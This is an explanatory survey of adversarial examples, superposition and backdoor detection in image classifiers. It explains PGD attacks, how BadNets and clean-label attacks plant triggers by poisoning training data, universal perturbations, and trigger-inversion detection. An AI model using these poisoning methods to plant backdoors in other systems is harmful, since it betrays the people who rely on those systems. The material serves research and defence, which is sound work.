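# Adversarial robustness, the internal structure of neural networks, and the detection of backdoors

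## Adversarial examples, backdoors and decision boundaries

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep its answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Image classifiers with ordinary training mostly lack it, even when nobody has tampered with them. An alteration too small for a person to notice can change the class they assign to a photograph. A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants by controlling part of a model's training. The attacker teaches the model to respond to a secret pattern, and the model behaves normally until that pattern appears in an input. In both cases, a small change to the input has a large effect on the output, and the effect depends on how the network processes information internally. Researchers have therefore tried to find backdoors with tools they built for studying robustness.

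### Small changes that alter the answer

A classifier f takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one class from a fixed set. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives the usual definition, under which a changed image x + δ is an adversarial example if δ stays within a limit ε and the classifier returns a different class than it does for x, although a person would still give the image its old label. An attack is untargeted if the attacker wants any wrong class and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

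The limit commonly uses one of two measures of the size of the change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) uses an L-infinity limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Under that limit an attacker may alter every value in the picture, but none by more than 8. Both norms are convenient stand-ins for visual similarity because they can be computed, but neither captures what looks the same to a person.

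An attacker who has the network's weights can search for δ by calculus. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, by adjusting the weights. The attack holds the weights still and raises the loss by adjusting the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way to do this, repeats one step:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here y is the correct label, and the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

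A search of this kind can get stuck on a minor peak and miss the worst case. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone, though they granted that there may be isolated higher peaks that such attacks don't find. This conjecture is why PGD became the usual test of robustness.

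The same work framed the defence as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training, where θ is the network's weights. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. This is called adversarial training, and a network trained this way is called a robust model, at least for the norm and limit the trainer chose. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Weng and colleagues trained for a backdoor experiment, ordinary training gave 90% clean accuracy on test images and 0% accuracy under PGD, while adversarial training gave 79.3% and 48.9%.

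### Planting a trigger

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the first backdoored image classifiers in *BadNets*, and Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. The attacker picks a few training images at random, stamps a black-and-white square of 3 × 3 pixels into a corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". A classifier trained on this data recognises dogs and trucks as well as any other classifier, but classifies them as birds when the square is in the corner.

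The square is the trigger and "bird" is the target class. The poisoning rate, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, define it, is the share of the training set that the attacker altered. In the CIFAR-10 experiment 75 images out of 50,000 were enough, a rate of 0.15%. The attack success rate measures the result:

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | true class of x ≠ target ]

where T stamps the trigger onto an image. The condition on the right leaves out real birds, which the model ought to call birds anyway.

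Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor, because the test images carry no trigger. Gu and colleagues worked with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without a backdoor, and at least 99.91% of the triggered images received the attacker's label.

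Inspecting the training data can expose such an attack, because the poisoned images are visibly mislabeled, such as a truck labeled "bird". The literature therefore calls the method dirty-label poisoning. Turner and colleagues hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000 in a training set, then ranked the set by loss using a small classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images. A person who checked the 300 images with the highest loss would have found about 20 of the poisoned ones.

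In clean-label poisoning, the attacker stamps the square only on images that really show birds, so the labels are correct. Stamping alone fails because the network can recognise a bird by its wings without using the square. Even with a quarter of a class stamped, the attack passed 50% success on only one of the ten classes. Turner and colleagues improved the attack with a method from the study of adversarial examples. They first perturbed each bird image with PGD, computed on a separate model, so that it still looked like a bird but was hard to classify, which made the square the easiest cue. With 75 such images, the attack passed 50% success on half of the classes. During training, the network kept misclassifying these images whenever the experimenters removed the square, so it had in effect learned the trigger instead of the bird.

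Clean-label attacks are still weaker than attacks that change labels. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes in its summary of the field that they need more poisoned images and have a lower success rate. Poisoning rates can be hard to compare because Turner and colleagues count poisoned images as a share of the target class, so their "6%" means 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set.

### Representations and the distance to a boundary

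Between the image and the answer, a network passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, the activations, and the list that a layer produces for a given input is its representation h. Many researchers suppose that a representation is approximately a sum

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

in which every v is a fixed direction that stands for some property of the input, a feature, and every a gives the strength of that property in this input. This is a hypothesis with a good deal of support. Stevinson and colleagues cite experiments that located directions for languages, board positions and places, and others in which an intervention along such a direction changed the output as expected. A layer may also hold more features than it has dimensions, in which case their directions cannot all stand at right angles (superposition).

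The last layer computes a score for each class c, called the logit, by taking the dot product of the representation h with a weight vector for that class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their logits are equal. In the space of representations, this boundary is flat and perpendicular to the difference between the two weight vectors.

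For a flat boundary, distance is a matter of school geometry. Let a linear classifier decide by the sign of w·x + b. The quickest way to change the sign is to move along w, since a step sideways changes nothing, and the shortest such path has the length

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and the length of w is 5, so the margin, the distance from x to the boundary, is 20/5 = 4. If the change is measured by the L-infinity norm instead, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 7, so changing each coordinate by about 2.86 is enough to reach the boundary. For an image, that sum includes thousands of weights, so changing each pixel by an amount too small to see can produce a large change in the score.

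A deep network is not linear, and nobody can read the margin of an input off a formula. One can still bound it from below. Suppose that the network's logits have L2 Lipschitz constant L, which means that a change of length ‖δ‖ in the input never moves the vector of logits by more than L‖δ‖. The answer changes only when some other class catches up with the winner. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the winning logit by some amount s and raise the rival's by the same s. The gap then shrinks by 2s while the logit vector moves by √2·s, so the gap can never shrink by more than √2 times the movement. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, drew the conclusion that no perturbation shorter than

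(logit gap) / (√2 · L)

can change the answer, where the gap is that between the winner and the runner-up. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the same bound. For a gap of 4 and L = 10 it comes to 4/14.14, or about 0.28.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If these range from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.28 spread evenly over all of them alters each by about 0.005, little more than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The real margin is usually much larger than this guaranteed minimum. One can compute L for a whole network by multiplying the constants of its layers, but this assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can in the same direction. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the gap for a variant of their bound on an ordinary network. The computed constant was about 40 times the steepest slope that they could find. The remaining steps loosened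 the bound further, and the certified distance was about 1/80 of the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack had found.

The corner square is a large change in this sense. It covers 9 pixels, or 27 values, and if each value goes from black to white, the change has an L2 length of √27, about 5.2, and an L-infinity size of 1, the maximum. It is inconspicuous because it covers so few pixels. A method for finding triggers therefore has to measure size in a way that suits the trigger, and a guarantee for small L2 perturbations gives no protection against a patch.

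### One change for many inputs

PGD computes a new perturbation δ for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single perturbation could change a network's answer on nearly all images. They looked for a vector v, with norm at most ξ, such that adding v to a randomly drawn image x changes the answer with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ now stands for the tolerated failure rate. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current v already changes the answer on an image, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra perturbation that takes the image across the nearest decision boundary, adds it to v, and shrinks v back to the permitted size.

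For each of the six ImageNet classifiers tested, adding a single fixed pattern changed the answer on between 78% and 94% of 50,000 images that had not been used to compute it. The pattern had an L-infinity limit of 10, while the largest value in an image averages around 250. For one of the networks, a pattern computed from only 500 images fooled it on more than 30% of the new ones, even though 500 images could not include one from each of its 1,000 classes. Each network also had more than one such pattern, since reshuffling the images used in the computation gave a different one each time, with hardly any overlap.

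A universal adversarial perturbation and a backdoor trigger are both single, fixed changes that work on many inputs. An attacker finds a universal perturbation by searching a finished network and has to take whatever pattern the search returns. With a trigger, the attacker chooses the pattern before or during training, and the network learns to respond to it. Li and colleagues stress this difference in what the attacker controls. They also distinguish the mechanisms, attributing adversarial weakness to differences in how models and people process inputs, and backdoors to a large network's capacity to learn an extra association.

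Universal perturbations and backdoor triggers are not completely distinct. Li and colleagues list attacks that compute a universal perturbation and then train the network to respond to it as a trigger. After training, any working trigger meets the main condition in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' definition of a universal perturbation, because it changes the network's answer on most inputs. Only the definition's limit on size excludes it. A search for small changes that work on many inputs might therefore find a planted trigger or an equivalent one, which is the idea behind trigger inversion.

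### What the defender holds

A defender's options depend on what they have access to, and they have the most options when they have the poisoned data. A company that trains its own model on a dataset from the internet has the stamped images on its disks, and can search for them by their loss, as in the experiment with 1,024 trusted images, or by the representations they produce.

Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't get the training set, only the weights and perhaps a handful of clean inputs. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) assumes a few clean samples for each model and makes more by altering their pixels ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor in this literature). *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) covers both the case where the defender has a few clean inputs and the case where the defender has only the model. A customer who can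 only send queries to a model on someone else's server has even less to work with, because without the weights they can't compute gradients or repair the model.

The defender does not know the trigger in any of these cases. Model-level detection tests whether a model contains a backdoor, preferably before anyone uses the model, while input-level detection tests whether a particular input carries a trigger and can wait until the attacker submits such an input.

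### The argument for detection

The case for finding backdoors with the tools of adversarial robustness rests on four premises:

1. How easily small changes fool a network depends on its internal structure.
2. A backdoor changes that structure.
3. A defender can measure the change without knowing the trigger.
4. Clean models do not show the same change.

The dependence on internal structure has the most direct support. Stevinson and colleagues built small networks in which they controlled how features overlap, and could use the overlaps to predict which perturbations PGD would find. They claim only that overlap is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, so there may be other causes. Other structural causes would support the argument equally well.

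A backdoor probably leaves a mark inside the network. Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Cassandra* that a backdoored network's decision boundaries have to shift because it must send triggered images to the target class while staying accurate on clean ones. Gu and colleagues had already found first-layer filters in their digit classifiers that seemed to respond only to the trigger. But a detector needs a mark large enough to find, and an attacker has good reason to keep it small.

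Zhang and colleagues offer a hypothesis that can be tested without the trigger. If a backdoored model's decision boundaries have moved closer to the clean images, a universal perturbation should need less strength to fool that model than to fool a clean one. Computing the perturbation requires only clean images. For each class, *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* instead compares a perturbation that makes the model assign a single image to that class with one that does so for many images. It reports that the two perturbations activate similar neurons only when the class is the backdoor's target.

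The claim about clean models is the one most in doubt, and evidence against it appeared before anyone had published a backdoored image classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbations sent most images to a few dominant classes, although they had not targeted those classes and nobody had tampered with the networks. A small pattern that sends many different images to the same class is much like a backdoor trigger, and researchers have since found patches that behave so much like triggers in clean models that they call them natural backdoors. If clean models show the same sign in a weaker form, a detector has to measure how small the change is, how many inputs it moves, and how far the suspected target class stands out from the rest.

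## Superposition and adversarial vulnerability

The case for finding backdoors with robustness tools starts from the claim that a network's internal structure affects how easily small changes to its input fool it. Researchers have tested this claim most directly for superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Because the features' directions overlap, changing one feature also shifts the readings of others. This spurious shift is called interference, and an attacker can combine many small changes so that their interference adds up.

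### How interference adds up

Suppose that every feature direction v in a representation h has length 1, and call a feature's strength in the input its activation a. The network reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is the interference. Each overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The cosine is 0 if the directions are perpendicular, 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are opposite.

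A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. If most features are absent from most inputs, few are active at once and the interference between them stays small. The network can remove much of it by subtracting a small constant from each feature's reading and setting negative results to zero. This works on ordinary inputs, where the interference is weak and disordered, but an attacker can change many features slightly at once and choose the sign of each change so that all the interference adds up in the same direction.

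Suppose a target feature overlaps each of 100 other features by 0.1, and an attacker can change each feature's activation directly by up to 0.05 (an L-infinity limit of 0.05). The attacker can then move the target's reading by 0.05 through its own activation and by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 through the others, for a total of 0.55. If the target were at right angles to the other features, its reading would move by at most 0.05.

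With an L2 limit of 0.05, the attacker has to divide the budget among the features. The best division is in proportion to the overlaps (1 for the target itself, 0.1 for each of the others), and it moves the reading by

0.05 × √(1² + 100 × 0.1²) = 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.07

The same geometry therefore multiplies the attacker's effect by 11 under an L-infinity limit, which lets the attacker change every coordinate a little, and by about 1.4 under an L2 limit, which restricts the total length of the change. Many weak overlaps are a serious weakness under the first limit but a minor one under the second. Most toy experiments on superposition use L2 limits, so they may understate how much interference weakens an image classifier against an L-infinity attack.

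### Vulnerability in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first experimental evidence for the connection. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of n numbers into m hidden units and then reconstruct the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each input number is one feature, and the matching column of W is its direction. A feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

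When trained on dense data with five features, a network with two hidden units represented only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, with the directions in each pair exactly opposite. At 90%, it represented all five in a pentagon.

Without superposition, the model reconstructs the first feature from the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small number, and an attacker can use every small entry. More training data wouldn't remove these entries, because superposition is the best solution on sparse data even when the data are unlimited.

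To measure the effect, Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations with an L2 length of one tenth of the average input's. Gradient search often failed, because a ReLU that outputs zero has no slope to follow. They instead calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used whichever did the most damage. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, which they computed as

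‖W‖² / m

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared weights. The column of a stored feature has a length of about 1 and adds about 1 to the sum, while an ignored feature adds nothing.

Part of this agreement follows from the geometry. As in the worked example, the best L2 attack moves a feature's reading by the budget times the square root of the summed squared overlaps, including the feature's overlap with itself. For directions of length 1, that sum is the number of features that share the target feature's dimension, as Elhage and colleagues define it. The squared error from an attack should therefore be proportional to features per dimension, unless the constant b and the ReLU filter it out. The experiment shows, beyond what the geometry implies, that the filtering a network learns from ordinary inputs doesn't protect it against inputs chosen by an attacker.

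Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to guess how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there were good explanations that did not involve it. In a brief experiment in the reverse direction, they found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks whose norm was 80% of the input's.

### Intervening in both directions

A correlation between superposition and vulnerability does not show which one causes the other, or whether something else causes both. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) intervened on superposition and vulnerability in turn, using the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units.

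Gorton and Lewis first trained 30 networks on data that ranged in sparsity from features that were always present to features present a tenth of the time. Sparser data produced more superposition and, on the whole, more vulnerability. A weakness of the design is that sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability. They expect this change to work against their result, because sparse inputs leave more of the ReLUs at zero, where a small perturbation has no effect.

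Then they trained new networks at the same sparsity levels on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the network trained without adversarial inputs. Both kinds of network had equally sparse inputs, so sparsity can't account for the difference.

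The paper gives the formula for features per dimension as ‖W‖² / n, which looks like a slip, because n is the number of features (100) in its description of the experiment. If the network stored all 100 features at length 1, this formula would give 1, but in the paper, values above 1 indicate superposition. Dividing by the 20 hidden units instead, as Elhage and colleagues did, gives 5.

Vulnerability did not rise steadily with superposition. It dropped sharply when the features formed antipodal pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others, even when they represent the same number of features.

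The worked example is a simple case of this under the L-infinity norm. A feature in an antipodal pair shares its dimension with one other feature, so it has half a dimension to itself. By Elhage and colleagues' measure, so does the target with 100 weak overlaps, since its squared overlaps sum to 2. An L-infinity attack can multiply the effect on the antipodal feature's reading by 2 and the effect on the other target's reading by 11. But under an L2 limit both gains are √2. Gorton and Lewis used an L2 attack, so the drop at antipodal pairs still needs an explanation.

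### Which features robust training removes

Adversarial training could reduce interference by turning features away from each other or by making the network store fewer of them. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that the network stores fewer. In toy networks of the same size, adversarial training left more features without a direction than ordinary training did at all four sparsity levels tested, from 78% to 90%. Elimadi chose this range because both kinds of network drop most features at lower sparsity and keep them all at very high sparsity.

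To find out which features disappear, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The 70 weak features represented non-robust features, which help on clean data but are easy for small perturbations to overwrite. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, while the ordinary networks dropped none at 88% and 90% sparsity.

The experiment's design almost guarantees its clean result. At 90% sparsity, about three of the strong features are active at a time, each with a value near 5.7, so a typical input has a length of nearly 10. The attack may change the input by up to a tenth of that length, or about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. This is several times what the attacker needs to overwrite any weak feature, so a network trained against such attacks gains little by storing it. Elimadi acknowledges that results can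 depend on the ratio between the two strengths. The experiment shows that robust training can lower superposition by discarding fragile features, but a toy network can't show whether real networks have such a sharp division between strong and weak features.

### Superposition in trained image classifiers

Researchers have no list of the features in a real network, so they cannot count them directly. Instead, they usually train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on a layer's activations. The SAE turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of them nonzero, and then reconstructs the original vector from those few. Each position in the list is a candidate feature with its own direction. Some SAEs keep the list sparse by penalising large entries, and others keep only the k largest.

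Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on an ordinary version of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and on three versions adversarially trained against L2 attacks of increasing size. They reasoned that an SAE with a fixed number of active features should make larger errors when a layer packs in more features. With 8, 16 or 32 active features allowed, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They could think of no cause other than lower superposition. Another possible cause is that the activations of a robust network may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to compress even if no features overlapped.

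They also counted active SAE features under attack. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated about 126 features on average, compared with 351 after a PGD attack and 128 after the single-step fast gradient sign method. In the earlier stages, PGD raised the count by between 12% and 39%. This is roughly what one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features and the effect builds up from layer to layer. But the SAEs were trained on ordinary activations, and an unusual vector may take more features to describe, whatever the cause.

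It is also unclear which network these numbers describe. The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, but the last stage of a ResNet-18 has 512 channels. A final width of 2,048 matches ResNet-50, a larger network, as the descriptions of both networks in Stevinson and colleagues confirm. Either the paper lists the wrong widths or the experiment used a different network. The comparison between ordinary and robust versions holds in both cases, but anyone repeating it would need to know which network was used.

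*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. The paper applies Shannon entropy to SAE activations to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry the same features without interference. Superposition is present when this estimate exceeds the layer's actual number of neurons. Adversarial training lowered the estimate when the task was hard for the size of the network, but could raise it when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare. A network can therefore become more robust without storing fewer features, at least by this measure, so a low feature count isn't a general sign of robustness.

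### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

A stronger test is to predict a particular attack from a network's weights. Stevinson and colleagues did this in networks small enough to analyse completely. Each input holds some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, h = Wₑx, and computes the logit of each class c as w_c · h. When m is smaller than k, the class directions have to overlap. One can recompute the correct class after a perturbation, so an attack counts as a success only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

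Their Proposition 1 gives the best L2 perturbation for raising the logit of a target class t over that of the source class s:

δ is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The proof starts from the gap between the two logits, which is (w_t − w_s) · h. A perturbation δ changes h by Wₑδ, so it changes the gap by δ · Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for δ of a given length, this dot product is largest when δ points in the same direction as the fixed vector Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

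The change to input i is therefore proportional to vᵢ · (w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input. If all the classes had perpendicular directions, the attack would change only the evidence for s and t. When directions overlap, it can also change the evidence for other classes. Suppose that class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and an attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. If class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, the dot product is 0 and the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If it has the direction (1, −1)/√2, the dot product is −√2, and lowering the evidence for class 3 becomes an important part of the attack. Both networks store three classes in two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine the attack.

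Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD on trained networks and compared the resulting perturbations with those given by the formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and fell to 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions scored about 0. An independent replication in 2026 obtained values close to 1, probably because its PGD runs continued after the network's answer first changed.

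These figures are less impressive than they look because the network is linear. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and when two classes dominate the output, that gradient points almost exactly along Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s), with or without superposition. In the replication, targeted attacks still matched the formula when every class had its own dimension, but they failed to change the answer. In the smallest network, even random perturbations that happened to succeed had a similarity of 0.64 to the formula, so a fairly high value there doesn't require an optimized attack.

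The better evidence is what happens to the success of attacks as the overlap changes. With as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under attack, fell steeply:

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
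|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The decline appears in every column, but the individual numbers differ from the paper's, partly because the replication trained its networks four times as long and partly because it restarted PGD from several random points. The paper describes these restarts, but its released code omits them.

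In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

The same geometry may explain why an adversarial example made for one network often transfers to another, meaning that it fools both. If one network's representation is a rotated copy of another's, all the dot products are the same, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations in the training data to control how similar the networks became. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs became active together in pairs, 33% transferred. When a cyclic pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features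 in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. In the replication, the rates differed, but the three conditions ranked in the same order.

### From the toy to vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. They inserted a layer of m units just before the class logits to control again how much the class directions overlap. For every successful attack, they calculated how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's logit and compared this with the push expected from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the source and target classes, which would have matched automatically.

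On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the correlation fell from 0.89 with 2 units to 0.16 with 10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100. An attack that caused a truck to be classified as a car also lowered the score for horses and raised the score for ships, as expected from the geometry of the last layer.

The effect did not depend on the inserted layer. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, also made representations use fewer dimensions. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

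A high correlation in a very narrow layer is easy to overrate. A layer with only two dimensions offers few ways to move a representation from one class to another, and any such movement will affect the other classes in much the same pattern. The correlation describes the form of an attack but gives little evidence about whether the network would have been safe without the overlap.

The results on that question count against a strong version of the theory, because removing most of the overlap in the last layer left the network almost as easy to fool. Widening the layer from 2 units to 10 reduced the average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%. Accuracy under a PGD attack that changed pixel values by at most 2 out of 255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise along with clean accuracy, so Stevinson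 and colleagues argue that vulnerability isn't just a symptom of low capacity. Arora and colleagues (2026) agree in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the different trends help to separate vulnerability from low capacity.

Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible. Arora and colleagues point out that the experiment measures interference between class directions at the end of the network and does not apply Proposition 1 to features recovered from earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues examined SAE features in a larger vision transformer, but they present this as preliminary.

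### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that networks with more superposition also have more features, so an attacker may just have more features to work with, and the overlap may be a side effect. The experiment by Elhage and colleagues can't rule this out, because sparser data increased both together, but the table above can. The network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy under attack, while the one with only 8 classes in 2 dimensions kept 11.1%. The replication shows the same pattern (70.5% against 18.7%). In these toy networks, how tightly the classes are packed matters more than how many there are.

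Critics have also questioned ‖W‖² / m as a measure of superposition because it depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU classifier without bias terms, doubling a layer's weights quadruples the measure but leaves every classification unchanged.

This objection does not apply to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. The network uses the same matrix to store features and to read them out, and its loss compares the output with the input, so doubling the weights would ruin the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues also defined a measure for single features that does not depend on scale, and it broadly agrees with the coarser one. But because this answer relies on the design of their experiment, one can't carry ‖W‖² / m over to an ordinary classifier.

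The hardest objection to assess concerns network shape. If narrow layers force more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow and wide ones with the same number of parameters and the same performance, but Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that the deep and narrow networks were harder to fool.

Defenders of the superposition account reply that it doesn't predict this. Two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of neurons might have similar amounts of superposition, regardless of how the neurons are divided into layers. Critics answer that a narrow layer still has to hold more information per neuron than a wide one if both carry the same information about the input. The two sides disagree about whether superposition is a property of a layer or of a whole network, and the toy models don't help resolve this because they have only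 one hidden layer. Depth also changes much else about a network, so the result is weaker evidence against the superposition account than a direct intervention would be. It is still evidence against any simple rule that narrower layers make a network less robust.

### How much superposition explains

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They argue that it could explain several facts, including why adversarial perturbations look like noise (they push on many unrelated features), why attacks transfer, and why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy (losing superposition reduces the network's capacity). These explanations are plausible, but most of the facts were known beforehand and have other explanations.

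Adversarial examples can occur without superposition. A linear classifier that computes a single score from thousands of pixels has no features to pack together, but an L-infinity attack can still fool it. The toy networks support the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues expect it to matter most where a network is short of capacity and to be a secondary cause elsewhere.

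Nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability in a network of practical size. That would require changing the amount of superposition throughout a real classifier, without changing the rest of the network, and then attacking it. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this, so they could only change robustness and look for an effect on superposition. Stevinson and colleagues could change the overlap directly, but only in the last layer, where reducing it made little difference to how often attacks succeeded.

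## What adversarial training changes in a network's representations

Adversarial training can make a full-size network more robust, and the resulting representations differ a good deal from those of an ordinarily trained copy. The meaning of this difference depends on why the ordinary network was easy to fool. It may have learned real but fragile regularities in the images, or it may have learned something that isn't true of them.

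### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that fragile regularities are a large part of the cause. They use "feature" more broadly than the research on superposition does, for any function f that turns an image into a number, whether or not a network represents it. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

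average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

average of [ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Suppose that feature A averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1, while feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of either feature gives the right class 84% of the time, so training only for accuracy favors neither. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 lowers A's accuracy to 79% and B's to 16%, which is much worse than guessing.

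Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does in a model of this kind, where each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. When the features vary independently, the best ordinary classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.1/0.01 = 10. Training against small L2 attacks replaces each variance σ² by

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

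where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. With λ = 10 the variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights 0.84 and 0.73. Both features are still in the data, but the classifier no longer relies mainly on the fragile one.

### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and picked a target class for every training image. They perturbed each image slightly until the classifier assigned it to the target class, then relabeled it as that class. The new training set looks mislabeled to a person, since a picture of a dog may be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

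With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it reached 87.9%.

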